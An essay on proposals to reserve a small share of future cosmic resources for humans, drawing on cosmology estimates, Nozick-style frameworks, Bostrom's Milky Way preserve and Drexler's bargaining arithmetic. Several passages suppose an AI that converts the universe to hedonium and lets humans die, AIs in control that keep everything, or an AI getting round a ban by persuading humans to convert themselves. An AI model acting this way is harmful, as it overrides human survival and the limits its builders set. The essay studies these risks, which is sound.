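# Reserving a protected share of resources for humans: proposals, objections and enforcement

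## What a reserved share is, and whose wants it could meet

A reserved share is a part of total resources that humans are sure to keep whatever happens to the rest. These are mostly resources of the far future, when a civilisation that began on Earth might have spread to other galaxies and most of its minds might be digital, running on computers instead of brains. In the simplest version, humans keep one galaxy, the Milky Way, and everything else goes to other uses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a preserve in 2014, and later proposals reserve a percentage of resources, an income or a set of property rights instead. They all rely on the claim that a very small part of what an advanced civilisation could command would satisfy nearly all human wants.

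### How much there is to divide

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, measured its size in units of power. Humanity controls about 12 trillion watts (this figure is now too low, but not by enough to affect the comparison). The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, some thirty trillion times as much. The Milky Way's output is about a hundred billion times the Sun's, and the output of all the galaxies within reach is about a billion times the Milky Way's. If the Milky Way's starlight alone were divided equally among ten billion people, each would get the output of ten Suns, which is more than 300 trillion times the 12 trillion watts given above for all of humanity.

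"Within reach" has a precise meaning. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth now will never arrive at galaxies beyond a certain distance. Let a(t) stand for the scale of space at time t, with today's scale set at 1. The furthest that light can get, measured on a map of the universe as it is today, is

R = ∫ c dt / a(t), summed from now to the infinite future.

Space expands during a journey, so each later year of travel covers less distance as measured today. In the standard model of cosmology, distances eventually double every 12 billion years, and the total distance that can be reached approaches about 16.5 billion light years, measured in today's distances. Ord calls the sphere of that radius the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies.

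Other counts are far lower. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg 2013), which worked out how few resources a civilisation would need to send self-copying probes to other galaxies, found 4.13 billion galaxies within range of probes launched at 99% of the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 116 million at 50%. Two differences in method explain most of the gap with Ord's estimates. First, Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast after launch, and the expansion of space slows them, which cuts their range by up to half. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, a probe with half the range reaches only an eighth of the galaxies. Ord's estimates for slower craft assume that they keep their speed. Second, Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright galaxies, about 170 billion in the observable universe (the number also given in *A Map of the Universe*), while Ord's density estimate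 implies 400 billion. After correction for these differences, the two papers' counts are within about a tenth of each other.

The number of reachable galaxies falls again if settlers have to stay in touch with home. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) treats the maximum distance as a fixed total that the outward journey and every signal between colony and home use up. Even for a craft at nearly the speed of light, one message home halves the range, and Ord counts about 2 billion galaxies within that smaller sphere. Each year of delay loses only about one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies, although a billion years would lose about a fifth. Other civilisations could matter more than delay. *Other civilizations would recover 84% of our cosmic resources* gives that figure as a best guess at the share other spacefaring civilisations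 would collect if humanity did not. The guess depends on treating humanity's choices as evidence about those of similar civilisations. On purely causal reasoning, the same analysis found its hypothesis mostly incorrect.

All these numbers depend on the assumption that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) makes the same assumption and warns that a change in cosmology could change the picture dramatically. In March 2025, Berkeley Lab (2025) reported hints that dark energy changes over time, based on the largest three-dimensional map of the universe yet made. The Dark Energy Survey published its full results in January 2026, and according to Live Science's *'The dream has come true'*, they fit two leading models equally well. In November, *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) described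 new evidence that the expansion is slowing, and even a remote possibility that it will reverse.

How this would affect the endowment depends on w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, which equals −1 if the density is constant. Ord explains that the reachable region stays finite if w is between −1 and −1/3. If w is between −1/3 and 0, the sum above grows without limit and a traveller could pass any number of galaxies, though rival civilisations and the decay of matter might still keep one civilisation's portion finite. If w is below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms.

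The uncertainty about the total matters little for a reserved share. Even on the lowest count here, 116 million galaxies, one galaxy is about a hundred-millionth of the whole. The size of the requested share matters more. Measured by starlight, 0.01% of Ord's endowment equals about 100,000 Milky Ways, so reserving 0.01% would take far more than reserving one galaxy, even if both sound like almost nothing.

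### Wants that fill up and values that do not

A resource-satiable preference is one that a limited amount of resources can almost fully meet. Somebody who wants a long and healthy life, a good house, friends, and time to travel will notice the difference between one planet and none, but probably not between a thousand galaxies and a million. On a linear value, twice the resources do twice the good, without limit. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, is usually linear, so a second galaxy full of happy beings is worth as much as the first. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an introduction to the idea in terms of decision theory, describes the difference by the shape of the curve that relates how good an outcome is to the resources spent on it. A linear value gives a straight line, while a satiable preference gives a curve that flattens out as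 resources increase.

The table rates three shares of the endowment on a scale where 100 means having all of it.

| Share held | Resource-satiable preference | Logarithmic preference | Linear value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90 or more | 88 | 0.01 |
| 1% | closer still to 100 | 94 | 1 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The "90 or more" comes from Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), which uses it to argue for a 0.01% human share. It is their judgement of how an ordinary person would see the matter, and nobody has measured it. The middle column checks it against a logarithmic preference, under which every doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, so further resources always add value, but at a diminishing rate. If zero is humanity's present power use and 100 is the output of every reachable galaxy, the 0.01% share scores 88, close to their figure, while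 the Milky Way alone scores only 73. A person with this preference would therefore get most of what the universe could offer from one galaxy, but might reasonably insist on more.

Both sides can give up little by splitting resources when one has satiable preferences and the other values resources linearly. If they instead fought over the whole endowment, the winner would take everything. On a scale where each side values the whole endowment at 100 and nothing at 0, a contest that humans win with probability p is worth 100p to humans and 100(1 − p) to the other party. A split that leaves humans 0.01% is worth at least 90 to them and 99.99 to the other party. Humans therefore do better with the split whenever p is below 0.9, and the other party does better whenever p is above 0.0001. Both prefer the split when p is between those values, even without counting anything the contest would destroy.

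If both parties value resources linearly, humans would insist on a share larger than p and the other side would refuse to give more than p. Only the damage from fighting could then give them a reason to agree.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The split in this example is a Pareto improvement before the parties know who will be strong. Once one side has clearly won, carrying out the split is no longer an improvement for everybody, because a winner that values resources linearly could gain another 0.01 by taking the humans' share as well.

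The linear side wants the remainder so badly partly because humans use resources inefficiently. Shulman and Bostrom introduced the term super-beneficiary for a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than any human. Digital minds could qualify in several ways. They could run thousands of times faster than a brain, they need no food or housing, and copying one takes only hardware. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, if the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Hedonium, the limiting case, is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources, whether or not the result resembles a person.

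Both humans and digital minds could have wants that are easily satisfied or wants that have no limit. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind could have a preference as easily satisfied as wanting at least fourteen stars to exist. Some humans, meanwhile, hold linear values. *Stratified utopia* proposes using nearby resources to satisfy everyday values and distant galaxies to satisfy more exotic ones. In the discussion of that proposal, one contributor expected many people to care about the number of happy beings without any ceiling. If so, several groups would lay claim to the distant galaxies.

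There are also human wants that no share could meet, however large. A person who wants to be richer than everyone else would not be satisfied with one galaxy if a neighbour had two. Owning the Milky Way would not satisfy someone who wants there to be no cruelty anywhere, because that want also concerns what happens in other galaxies.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, raises a different doubt, about how much satisfying ordinary wants would achieve. He writes that people asked to picture utopia may describe a society like today's, without its worst flaws and with plenty of what people currently want. He calls this common-sense utopia, and a reserved share could very plausibly provide it. But he thinks the step from the present world to common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the step from there to the best feasible futures. If he is right, a human share could fully achieve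 its purpose and still have little effect on how good the future is, because nearly all the value would depend on what happens to the rest of the resources.

### Who is giving to whom

The probability p in the example above also helps to separate situations that are easy to confuse.

Humans may be in control and choose to give most resources away. In that case p is close to 1, nobody can force them to give, and the reserved share is what they keep. Their reasons for giving would have to be moral, such as a belief that digital minds' well-being counts, or enough doubt about the matter to hedge. Doubt is also a reason to keep something. Shulman and Bostrom find it plausible that a person unsure about the ethics of creating new beings should set aside some resources for existing humans, even if that person thinks super-beneficiaries would probably make better use of them.

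Self-interest can be enough to bring parties of comparable power to an agreement. The arithmetic of the split applies most directly to such bargains, though each party still has to believe that the other will keep to the terms.

If AIs are in control and humans have no realistic chance of taking anything back, p falls below one in ten thousand and a split is no longer a good bargain for the AIs. An AI that left humans a galaxy would give up very little, but it would get nothing in return, so it would need some other motive, perhaps a slight concern for humans or an earlier commitment. Much loose argument about reserved shares seems to come from showing that a split would be a good bargain and then assuming that a party with no need to bargain would offer it anyway. The situations can also follow one another, since humans who give away most of the galaxies while they are in charge may later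 depend on the recipients' goodwill.

### Territory, income or ownership

A share can be a territory, such as the galaxy in the opening example or the nearby region in *Stratified utopia*. Its holders can live off its resources without relying on payments from anyone. But a territory doesn't grow with the economy outside it, and someone has to be able to keep control of it.

An income is a claim to regular payments, such as a universal basic income funded by taxation. It requires no separate human region, but it ends if the payer stops paying, and its value depends on who else qualifies. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case where digital minds copy themselves quickly and have at least as strong a claim to payment as humans do. An equal payment to everyone would then have to fall towards the cost of running a digital mind, which is less than a human needs to survive.

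With an ownership stake, humans hold property in the wider economy, such as company shares or land, and other beings may do all the work. Shulman and Bostrom mention preserved human property rights as one possible arrangement. If the economy grows a thousandfold, a 0.01% stake becomes worth a thousand times as much, unlike a fixed territory or a fixed income. But the stake lasts only as long as the law that protects it, and by the time the economy has grown that much, humans may be a small minority of those living under that law.

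In any of these forms, a permanent guarantee is meant to produce lock-in, a decision or institution that later generations cannot undo. This permanence is meant to protect humans, but it also fixes a division of the universe at a time when people know very little about what the universe could be used for. MacAskill thinks present generations should assume they have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like, and he thinks committing now to one particular vision would be a great mistake. A reserved share commits only a small part of the endowment to human use, but the terms on which the rest goes to others could be just as hard to reverse.

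## Separate communities under one guarantor, 1974 to 2014

A society can avoid committing everybody to a single vision of the future by fixing only a few general rules and letting people form whatever communities they like. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave this idea its best-known form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in a final chapter he had first presented at a symposium on utopia in 1969. He was writing about human communities and did not propose reserving a share of resources for anyone. But a reserved share that humans governed themselves would be one such community among others, and it would face most of the problems he ran into.

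### Worlds that anyone may create and leave

Nozick starts with a thought experiment in which you imagine a world to live in, and it comes into existence along with its inhabitants. Every rational inhabitant then has the same power, and may stay or leave for a world of their own imagining, whose inhabitants may leave in turn. Nozick calls a world with this freedom an association, and a world that forbids some of its inhabitants to emigrate an "east-berlin". An association is stable if no member can imagine another association that they would rather live in and that they believe would last.

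Nobody can run a stable association as a tyrant, because the subjects would be better off in the same world without the tyrant and would leave for it. The same applies to any group that the others would be better off without, so a stable association contains no smaller group whose members would all be better off in an association of their own. Nozick relates this condition to what economists call the core, the set of divisions of goods that no coalition can improve on for all its members by withdrawing and sharing out its own assets.

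He then works out what each member would receive. Suppose a group produces 100 units of whatever it values, and 108 once Ana joins. The group will give her at most 8, since at 9 the others would lose by admitting her. If it offers only 5, a rival association that values her equally could offer 6, and another could offer 7. Ana can imagine as many rivals as she likes, so they can't collude to keep her share down. The offers rise to about 8, which is her marginal contribution, the amount she adds by joining. Firms competing for a worker in a perfectly competitive market would also pay her marginal contribution.

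Nozick called this argument intuitive and did not prove that any stable association exists. He described a case without one, in which a community of n members produces n² units and divides them equally. Each member gets n, so people will always leave for a larger community. A stable world is also not necessarily good. If all the inhabitants accept some other principle for dividing what they have, they will follow it, and Nozick conceded that the principle might be "quite atrocious".

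The creator of a world could also cheat by imagining inhabitants who want nothing more than to live in it as slaves, and so would never leave for a rival world. Nozick rules this out by stipulating that creators may not describe people in a way that ensures, logically or by any causal process the creator knows of, that they will most want to live in that particular world.

### Three versions of the framework

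People cannot create worlds at will, so the nearest real equivalent is what Nozick calls the framework, a wide range of communities that people can found, shape, leave, and join if the members admit them. His main argument for it is that people differ. He lists about three dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Frank Sinatra, and asks what single society would be best for them all. Even if such a society existed, he thinks nobody could design it by reasoning alone, but people might eventually find it by trying many communities and abandoning the bad ones. Utopians with conflicting visions could also support the framework together, as long as they relied on persuasion rather than force.

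Communities within Nozick's libertarian framework need not be libertarian themselves. A community may do things that Nozick would not allow a state to do, such as banning books or regulating its members' sex lives, and a commune may refuse to let anyone opt out of equal sharing. A central authority stops communities from invading or robbing one another, settles disputes that they can't settle peacefully, and enforces each person's right to leave. Nozick regards this framework as equivalent to the minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else.

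The political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2003) took toleration further in *The Liberal Archipelago*. Norton (2003), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that the title's metaphor treats a liberal society as the sea and its associations as the islands. Many liberal writers of the time wanted to give minority groups special rights to protect their cultures, while expecting them to respect their own members' liberties. Kukathas rejected both ideas. In his view, groups get no special rights, but they may run themselves as illiberally as they like, and members who object can leave. His reason is freedom of conscience, because joining with others lets people live according to their beliefs, whether or not they chose those beliefs freely. He also distrusts a single authority at the top, and sees a free society as a set of competing and overlapping jurisdictions with no hierarchy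 among them.

The blogger Scott Alexander described a similar scheme in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He was worried about the rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others. If harm means only violence and theft, the rule ignores real but indirect damage, such as that from tobacco advertising. If harm includes indirect damage, anyone can demand a ban on anything by arguing that it weakens society. Alexander's solution is to let people separate. In his story, a wizard reveals an empty archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to sustain a colony. Each colony writes its own charter and may choose anything from absolute monarchy to direct democracy. A colony could ban advanced AI as an ordinary term of its charter, and later plans for a galaxy free of artificial general intelligence resemble such a charter.

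A central government, UniGov, has a short list of powers. Every community contributes to its army, which crushes any community that invades another. It stops communities from damaging others, for example through carbon emissions. It also prevents what Alexander calls memetic contamination, so nobody may broadcast unwanted films to a community or import televisions into one that has given them up. Anyone who wants to leave can get a free ticket from the nearest UniGov embassy, and UniGov destroys any city that coerces somebody into staying.

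UniGov goes well beyond Nozick's central authority in how it treats children. It enforces strict laws on child-rearing and requires every child to take a class, taught by a UniGov representative, about the other communities and how to reach them. It also runs a capital that admits anyone and charges higher taxes to people who leave a high-tax community after enjoying its benefits. Alexander noted the resemblance to Nozick's libertarian utopia but thought conservatives and leftists could also claim the scheme.

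### A practice that 95% of outsiders abhor

Imagine a religious community that flogs members who break its laws, and suppose that 95% of people elsewhere abhor this.

If the members are adults who joined knowing the penalty, all three versions allow the flogging. Nozick would even let people sell themselves into slavery. He also denies that the outsiders' disgust gives them any claim, whether 5% or 95% of them object, because knowing that other people live offensively does not violate anyone's rights, however unhappy it makes them. He left open the question of offensive behaviour on a village's public streets, where the majority can't avoid seeing it. Under Alexander's rules, UniGov would keep the community from broadcasting its floggings to people who don't want to see them. The outsiders might still argue that the practice damages them by spreading cruelty through the archipelago. Alexander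 was trying to escape this elastic idea of harm, and his scheme avoids it only if UniGov confines itself to damage as tangible as that from carbon emissions.

A man sentenced to thirty lashes might ask to leave his community before he receives them. Alexander's rule is that anyone who wants a ticket gets one at once. He had in mind an unhappy daughter of conservative Christians, but the rule as stated also covers a fleeing thief. Nozick's list of problems he has not solved includes a person who wants to leave after committing an offence that the community wishes to punish. Kukathas lets an association enforce its rules on its members and lets dissenters go, so someone must first decide whether the man is still a member.

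A nine-year-old girl born in the community has not agreed to its rules. Alexander's child-rearing laws would presumably forbid anyone to flog her, and they are the only laws through which outsiders' standards openly override a charter. Nozick believes that everyone has rights that no one may violate, which gives some ground for protecting her. But about children he says only that they present "yet more difficult problems" and that someone must make sure they learn of the alternatives, even if their parents object. Kukathas offers her the least protection, since he does not require groups to give their members liberal rights and her main remedy is to leave. His lecture *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?* (2001) starts from the tension between feminism and a doctrine that tolerates communities which may not respect women's interests.

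The last case is a community that might create digital minds that suffer in its rituals and design them to want no other life. A right to leave would not protect them, because they would never ask to leave. Nozick's stipulation against cheating rules this out in his thought experiment, but he did not carry it over into the framework. He had little reason to, since real communities could not design people. A civilisation that could do so would need a guarantor with the power to inspect how each community designs its members. None of the three authors provides for one, though Alexander's laws on child-rearing come closest.

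The guarantor would also have to decide whether such minds count. Nozick gives the right to leave to rational creatures, by which he means beings with whatever properties give humans their full rights, and he deliberately does not say what those properties are. Even a mind that counted and wanted to leave would need somebody to transfer it and supply hardware for it elsewhere. These problems matter more for a galaxy than for an island, because a galaxy has room for far more victims than have ever lived on Earth. Outsiders who care about suffering would have good reason to insist on inspection before agreeing to leave a galaxy alone.

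### Whether people can really leave

The right to leave may be worth less than it seems for adults too. Nozick acknowledges that finding out about other communities and moving to them takes resources, and that some communities will try to keep their members ignorant. He also thinks that "If you don't like it here, leave" has less force than "don't join" when said to someone who has spent much of a lifetime in a place that then changes its rules. He suggests that newcomers could demand a contract promising compensation if the community later departs from an agreed structure, and could use the money to leave. This doesn't help children born in the community, who have no chance to negotiate such a contract before joining.

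Alexander based his doubts on how people behave now. Almost no Americans move to Canada, although it is large and rich, most people there speak English, and many Americans prefer its policies. Moving between the fifty states is easier still, but few people do it for political reasons. They stay because of their property, family, friends and jobs, so he expected those who do leave a country to be mostly refugees with nothing to lose and the very rich. He concluded that the archipelago was not a practical solution to real problems, but he favoured moving some way towards it, for instance through online communities that set their own norms.

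This reluctance also weakens Nozick's economic argument. Ana could count on 8 units because she could leave without losing anything. If she would lose 3 units by moving, her community can keep her by giving her just over 5. A harsh community can likewise treat its members worse than another would and still keep them.

Critics of Kukathas think the right to leave should include the means to use it. Baccarini and Perhat argue in *Living According to Conscience* that people who want to leave need the capability to do so and to judge their own situation, as well as a ban on coercion. The legal scholar Janet Halley observes in *Culture Constrains* that raising a child in any culture implants that culture in the child. The girl in the example might therefore grow up never having seriously imagined leaving, even though nobody would stop her. Kukathas grants part of this in *Exit, freedom and gender*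 (2013), where he says that the nature and scope of the right depend on the group, the person's status within it and the society the person would enter.

Nozick's communities may all refuse a newcomer, so a person could be free to leave but have nowhere to go. Alexander's capital solves this problem, and his compulsory class partly answers Halley's point. But each such improvement gives the guarantor a larger role in other people's communities.

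### A guarantor that protects without ruling

Nozick saw that an authority strong enough to protect every community might abuse its strength, but he set the problem aside, saying that he had nothing special to add to the literature on federations and on checks and balances. Alexander relies on loyalty. His Christians and capitalists are proud of UniGov because it protects them from pressure to conform, but he names no institution that could stop it from misusing its army. The blogger unifixion, in *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, admires UniGov for having a single narrow task, the protection of exit. Alexander's own list of its tasks is longer. It includes war, pollution, broadcasting, schooling and taxes, and each calls for judgements that a community might bitterly dispute.

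Kukathas attacked Nozick on this point in *E pluribus plurum* (2011). He had already described a tension in the liberal state between providing a framework for separate lives and pursuing common purposes. He argued that even a minimal state must collect taxes, which could destroy communities that produce little surplus. If it guarantees that people can leave their communities, it must also decide how easy leaving should be. He concluded that the state would never be merely a framework, because it would have the power to "tax and restructure society in its own interests", and he thought that anarchy would serve Nozick's utopia better. He had not gone this far in his book. According to Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005), he sympathised there with some forms of anarchism but did not rule out every role for a state.

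Mark Friedman, who sets out these arguments in Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, makes two replies. The first is that Nozick was defending an idealised state, which could arise from anarchy by voluntary steps, so the bad behaviour of actual states does not refute him. This may well save Nozick's theory, but it is little help to humans who need an actual guarantor to protect them, perhaps for billions of years. Friedman's second reply is more useful to them. He knows of no territory where an orderly anarchy now protects people's rights, and he describes the anarchies that do exist as violent and chaotic. Without a guarantor, each island would have to defend itself or hope that its neighbours left it alone. Alexander likened UniGov to a night watchman, and later writers have proposed a nightwatchman AI that would do nothing but enforce the terms of a division.

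### Members who have little to offer

Nozick's argument that competition between associations will lead them to treat people well depends on those people having something that others want. Suppose Ana now lives among digital minds that do almost everything better and more cheaply than she can. She adds 1 unit a year and needs 10 to live. No association will offer her more than 1, however many compete for her. The argument for excluding the tyrant now applies to her too, because the others would be better off in an association without her. In the thought experiment she could imagine another world full of people who valued her, but in reality the others might already hold everything she needs to live on.

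Nozick's account does leave her some hope. He points out that living in an ordinary social network may benefit a person greatly while others give up almost nothing. Members may also make gifts or all adopt a principle of equal shares. But equal shares require everyone's agreement, and any highly productive member who disagrees can leave for a community without that principle. His most attractive picture of a stable association, in which people delight in one another's different talents, assumes that those talents are roughly equal.

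A reserved share would give humans the bargaining position that their labour no longer gave them. The test of the core depends on what each coalition could do with its own assets. If humans owned a galaxy, they could live on it even if nobody wanted their work, and they could turn down any joint arrangement that offered them less than they could get on their own.

The thought experiment assumes, however, that one world can affect another only by drawing away its members. Real communities can attack each other, so a weak community's property is only as safe as the guarantor makes it. UniGov can destroy a disobedient city because no single city can defeat the combined forces of all the others. If one community were stronger than the rest combined, or supplied nearly all of the guarantor's army, the guarantor could restrain it only with its consent.

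## One galaxy for humans, and growth for everyone, 2014 to 2018

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considered an AI that could reshape every galaxy within reach and that no guarantor could restrain. Humans could keep a galaxy only if the AI's builders had arranged it beforehand. The passage is short and comes from a discussion of which values to give such a system.

### An AI told to do what is right

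One option is to tell the AI to do whatever is morally right and leave it to work out what that is. Its builders would not have to settle ethics themselves, and an intellect much greater than theirs might answer moral questions that philosophers have not. If the AI found that there are no moral truths, it could follow a fallback instruction. Bostrom worried that it might discover what is morally right, and that acting on it might be terrible for humans.

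If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, an act is right only if no other available act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI would then do exactly what its builders asked by turning the accessible universe into hedonium. As Bostrom explained in *Science AMA series*, an online question-and-answer session, it might build computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and use it to run digital minds in euphoria. A human brain, even a simulated one, is a poor design for producing pleasure, so everyone now alive would probably die.

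Bostrom's compromise was to let the AI use a hundred billion galaxies to produce pleasure but leave "a small preserve, say the Milky Way", where humans and animals could live for billions of years and perhaps develop into something better. (Ord later estimated that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, which does not affect the argument.) Bostrom was inclined to prefer this outcome, and he inferred that anyone who shares the preference does not put acting permissibly above everything else, although they may still give morality great weight. Such a person should therefore hesitate to build an AI that always does what is right. Telling the AI to do only what is permissible, a weaker instruction, would not save the preserve either, because on this theory the best available act is the only permissible one.

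The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), doubted that the preserve was compatible with giving morality great weight. He thought the other galaxies were irrelevant because the choice affects only the Milky Way. He supposed that the Milky Way could hold 10²⁴ thriving beings as a preserve, or 10⁴⁵ even happier ones if the AI converted it. On those numbers, choosing the preserve would be far worse than any other wrong ever committed on Earth. He compared Bostrom's appeal to fractions with excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. But he shared Bostrom's intuitive preference for the preserve and did not know what he would choose.

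I think Häggström is right about the case as Bostrom set it up. Bostrom's programmer can hand over every galaxy without asking anyone, so a hedonist has no reason to settle for less. The fraction would matter in a bargain, where a hedonist who refused to give up one galaxy would risk losing all the others.

Readers discussed the objection in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 24* (2015), part of an online reading group on the book. One, diegocaleiro, replied that the universe might be infinite, in which case a finite amount of extra good might make no difference to the total. Another reader pointed out that no finite act would then matter. Diegocaleiro also suggested that people would be more likely to build the AI correctly if their descendants would let them use some of the galaxy's resources to explore what they could become. This is a better reply because it makes the preserve part of a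 bargain again. If promising one galaxy in 20 billion raised the chance of success by even a billionth, a hedonist would gain by making the promise. Once the AI existed, however, the promise could no longer raise that chance, and the hedonist would only lose by keeping it.

An AI's builders may not be able to choose its values. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considered whether moral truths exist, whether any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and whether anyone who knows them is compelled to follow them. If all three hold, and hedonistic utilitarianism is true, building a superintelligence would doom humanity whatever its builders told it. Häggström was sceptical that all these conditions hold. If they don't, the builders can choose the AI's values, and they face the dilemma between what is best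 for humanity and what is best for the universe.

They would also need a way to make the AI respect the preserve. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes a case where the resources that make a hundred humans happy could instead make a million super-beneficiaries ten times as happy, producing 100,000 times as much happiness. A system built to maximise well-being would make the exchange. Its builders could try to give it an unshakeable belief that humans are worth more than any number of super-beneficiaries, but this would distort its other reasoning. It might conclude that human DNA makes humans valuable, and then replace them with creatures that have human DNA and no feelings. A flat prohibition avoids this distortion, but it has to cover every action the builders want to prevent. For instance, a ban on converting the Milky Way might not stop the AI from persuading the galaxy's inhabitants to convert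 themselves.

Grace noted that resolving the conflict may not require a special rule. If people care about morality, an AI that followed their considered wishes would investigate morality on their behalf. It might then choose something like the preserve, because many people want to do a lot of good and also want to survive.

### A minute fraction of total resources

The preserve protects humans from one moral theory. Bostrom and two colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, later stated a more general condition that covers many values. It appears in their paper on governing superintelligent AI. The first version was *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* (2016), which they edited significantly in 2018, according to *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*. The wording below comes from the later version, *Public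 Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020).

They call the condition epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity. It requires realising a wide range of resource-satiable values once this is possible "using a minute fraction of total resources", provided they are values "to which there is little objection aside from cost-based considerations". The condition may cover a basic income for every human, as well as community projects, ideals and sentimental causes.

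Because of the clause about objections, a human share meets the condition only if what humans do with it is acceptable to the others, or at least not very objectionable. A hedonist objects to a human galaxy only because its matter could produce more pleasure elsewhere. That objection is about the use of resources, so the galaxy qualifies. But one member of Grace's reading group described a morality of noble struggle, whose followers might create more suffering than happiness. Somebody who thinks that reducing suffering is all that matters would object to their galaxy, however distant, even if its resources had no other use. The religious community that flogs its members would face the same objection.

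Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the cost with a basic income of $40,000 a year for everybody, along with futuristic healthcare and entertainment, paid for with 5% of the world's output. For 7.6 billion people, the income comes to about $300 trillion a year, so total output would have to be about $6 quadrillion. That is 50 to 75 times the 2017 level, depending on how one compares prices between countries. Reaching it would take about six doublings, or about 210 years if output kept doubling at the pace of output per person over the past century, roughly once every 35 years. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, expected output to double every year or even every month once machines could do what human brains do.

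They conclude from this that if the powerful were rich enough, it would be more important to make sure that none of them is completely indifferent than to make them more generous on average. A poor country that gives 0.1% of its output in foreign aid achieves little more than if it gave nothing. If a country were so rich that 0.1% could give everyone in the world an excellent life, going from nothing to 0.1% would matter enormously, and going from 0.1% to 10% might matter much less. The same reasoning applies to a planner who cares mostly about meat-eaters and only slightly about animals. In a poor economy, the planner permits factory farming because it makes meat cheap, but in a rich enough one, even slight concern for animals is enough to discourage it.

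They defend the condition partly by arguing that many people alive now would prefer such a future, especially those whose modest wants go unmet because resources are short. They also cite moral uncertainty, since a ruler who gives a claim some small probability of being right, and could satisfy it by giving up very little, has good reason to do so. Finally, they appeal to a duty to be generous, or at least "to not be a complete jerk".

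None of this forces anyone to comply. A footnote in the paper gives two ways to secure the condition, which are to let many actors with different values keep some influence over the future, or to make sure that at least one extremely powerful actor is generous enough. The first might give people power of their own to defend their share, while the second leaves them dependent on a benefactor. The paper gives a separate reason to prefer wide influence, since people's desire for power also seems to be satisfied quickly. Most would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

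Because digital minds could multiply their claims by copying themselves, Bostrom and colleagues also want rules on the creation of new minds.

### From fixed resources to a thousandfold

Powerful parties might also share because grabbing more isn't worth the risk. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued this in a 2018 talk to the effective altruism movement in London, and again in an essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). He was concerned with how people, companies and states would behave as AI came to automate nearly all work, including research. He did not discuss a reserve for humans among other kinds of minds, but the incentive he described could protect one if it works.

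Drexler starts with two parties, A and B, who divide one unit of resources. If A gains a tenth of a unit, B loses a tenth, so their interests are directly opposed. He then measures each party's utility, or how good an outcome is for it, by the logarithm of its resources. The parties' interests are still opposed, but when resources move from the poorer party to the richer one, the poorer party now loses more utility than the richer one gains.

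In the next step, the total grows by 50%. Both parties can now gain, but each still has good reason to be greedy. If they began with half a unit each and A takes 90% of the new total of 1.5 units, B is left with 0.15 units, less than a third of what it had.

With thousandfold growth, A could take 90% and B would still have 100 units, 200 times its original holding. Even with a 10% share, B would be better off than it started after any growth beyond fivefold. Drexler thinks that, to the parties today, the difference between getting half and getting nearly everything would then seem small compared with how far either outcome is from the present. A party that tried to grab the rest would also provoke opposition and might start a war that it would lose, or one that would destroy the world. He concludes that each party should aim for a division that looks reasonably fair to the others. He uses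 the name Paretotopia for reachable futures that nearly everyone today would strongly prefer to the present, and places it in the region of his diagram where all parties make very large gains.

### When a grab would pay

Drexler made the argument with diagrams, but a small calculation shows how much of it rests on the danger of conflict. A and B begin with half each, and the total will grow by a factor g. If they share equally, each gains ln g in log utility, where ln is the natural logarithm. If A takes 90%, it ends with 1.8g times its original holding and gains ln(1.8g). Let p be the probability that the attempt leads to a conflict that puts A back where it began, with no growth at all. The grab pays if

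(1 − p) × ln(1.8g) > ln g.

With 1.5-fold growth, sharing is worth 0.41 and a successful grab 0.99, so the grab is the better choice if p is below about 59%. With thousandfold growth, sharing is worth 6.91 and a successful grab 7.50, so the grab is better only if p is below about 8%.

A successful grab adds the same utility in both cases, because the difference between a 50% and a 90% share is ln 1.8, or 0.59, however large the total becomes. Growth has raised only the amount that A would lose if the attempt failed. If A were sure of winning, then under log utility it would have as much reason to grab in a rich world as in a poor one.

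Drexler concedes nearly this much in a note to the essay. Under log utility, going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, yet most people would care far more about the first. He takes this to show that log utility misdescribes people, whose wants are satisfied faster than it implies. The table therefore also includes a saturating utility, 1 − 1/x, where x is the party's final holding divided by its original one. It starts at zero and never exceeds 1. For each kind of utility, the table gives the highest risk of failure at which the grab is still worth attempting.

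| Growth in total resources | Linear value | Log utility | Saturating utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 71% | 59% | 47% |
| 10-fold | 47% | 20% | 5% |
| 1,000-fold | 44% | 8% | 0.04% |

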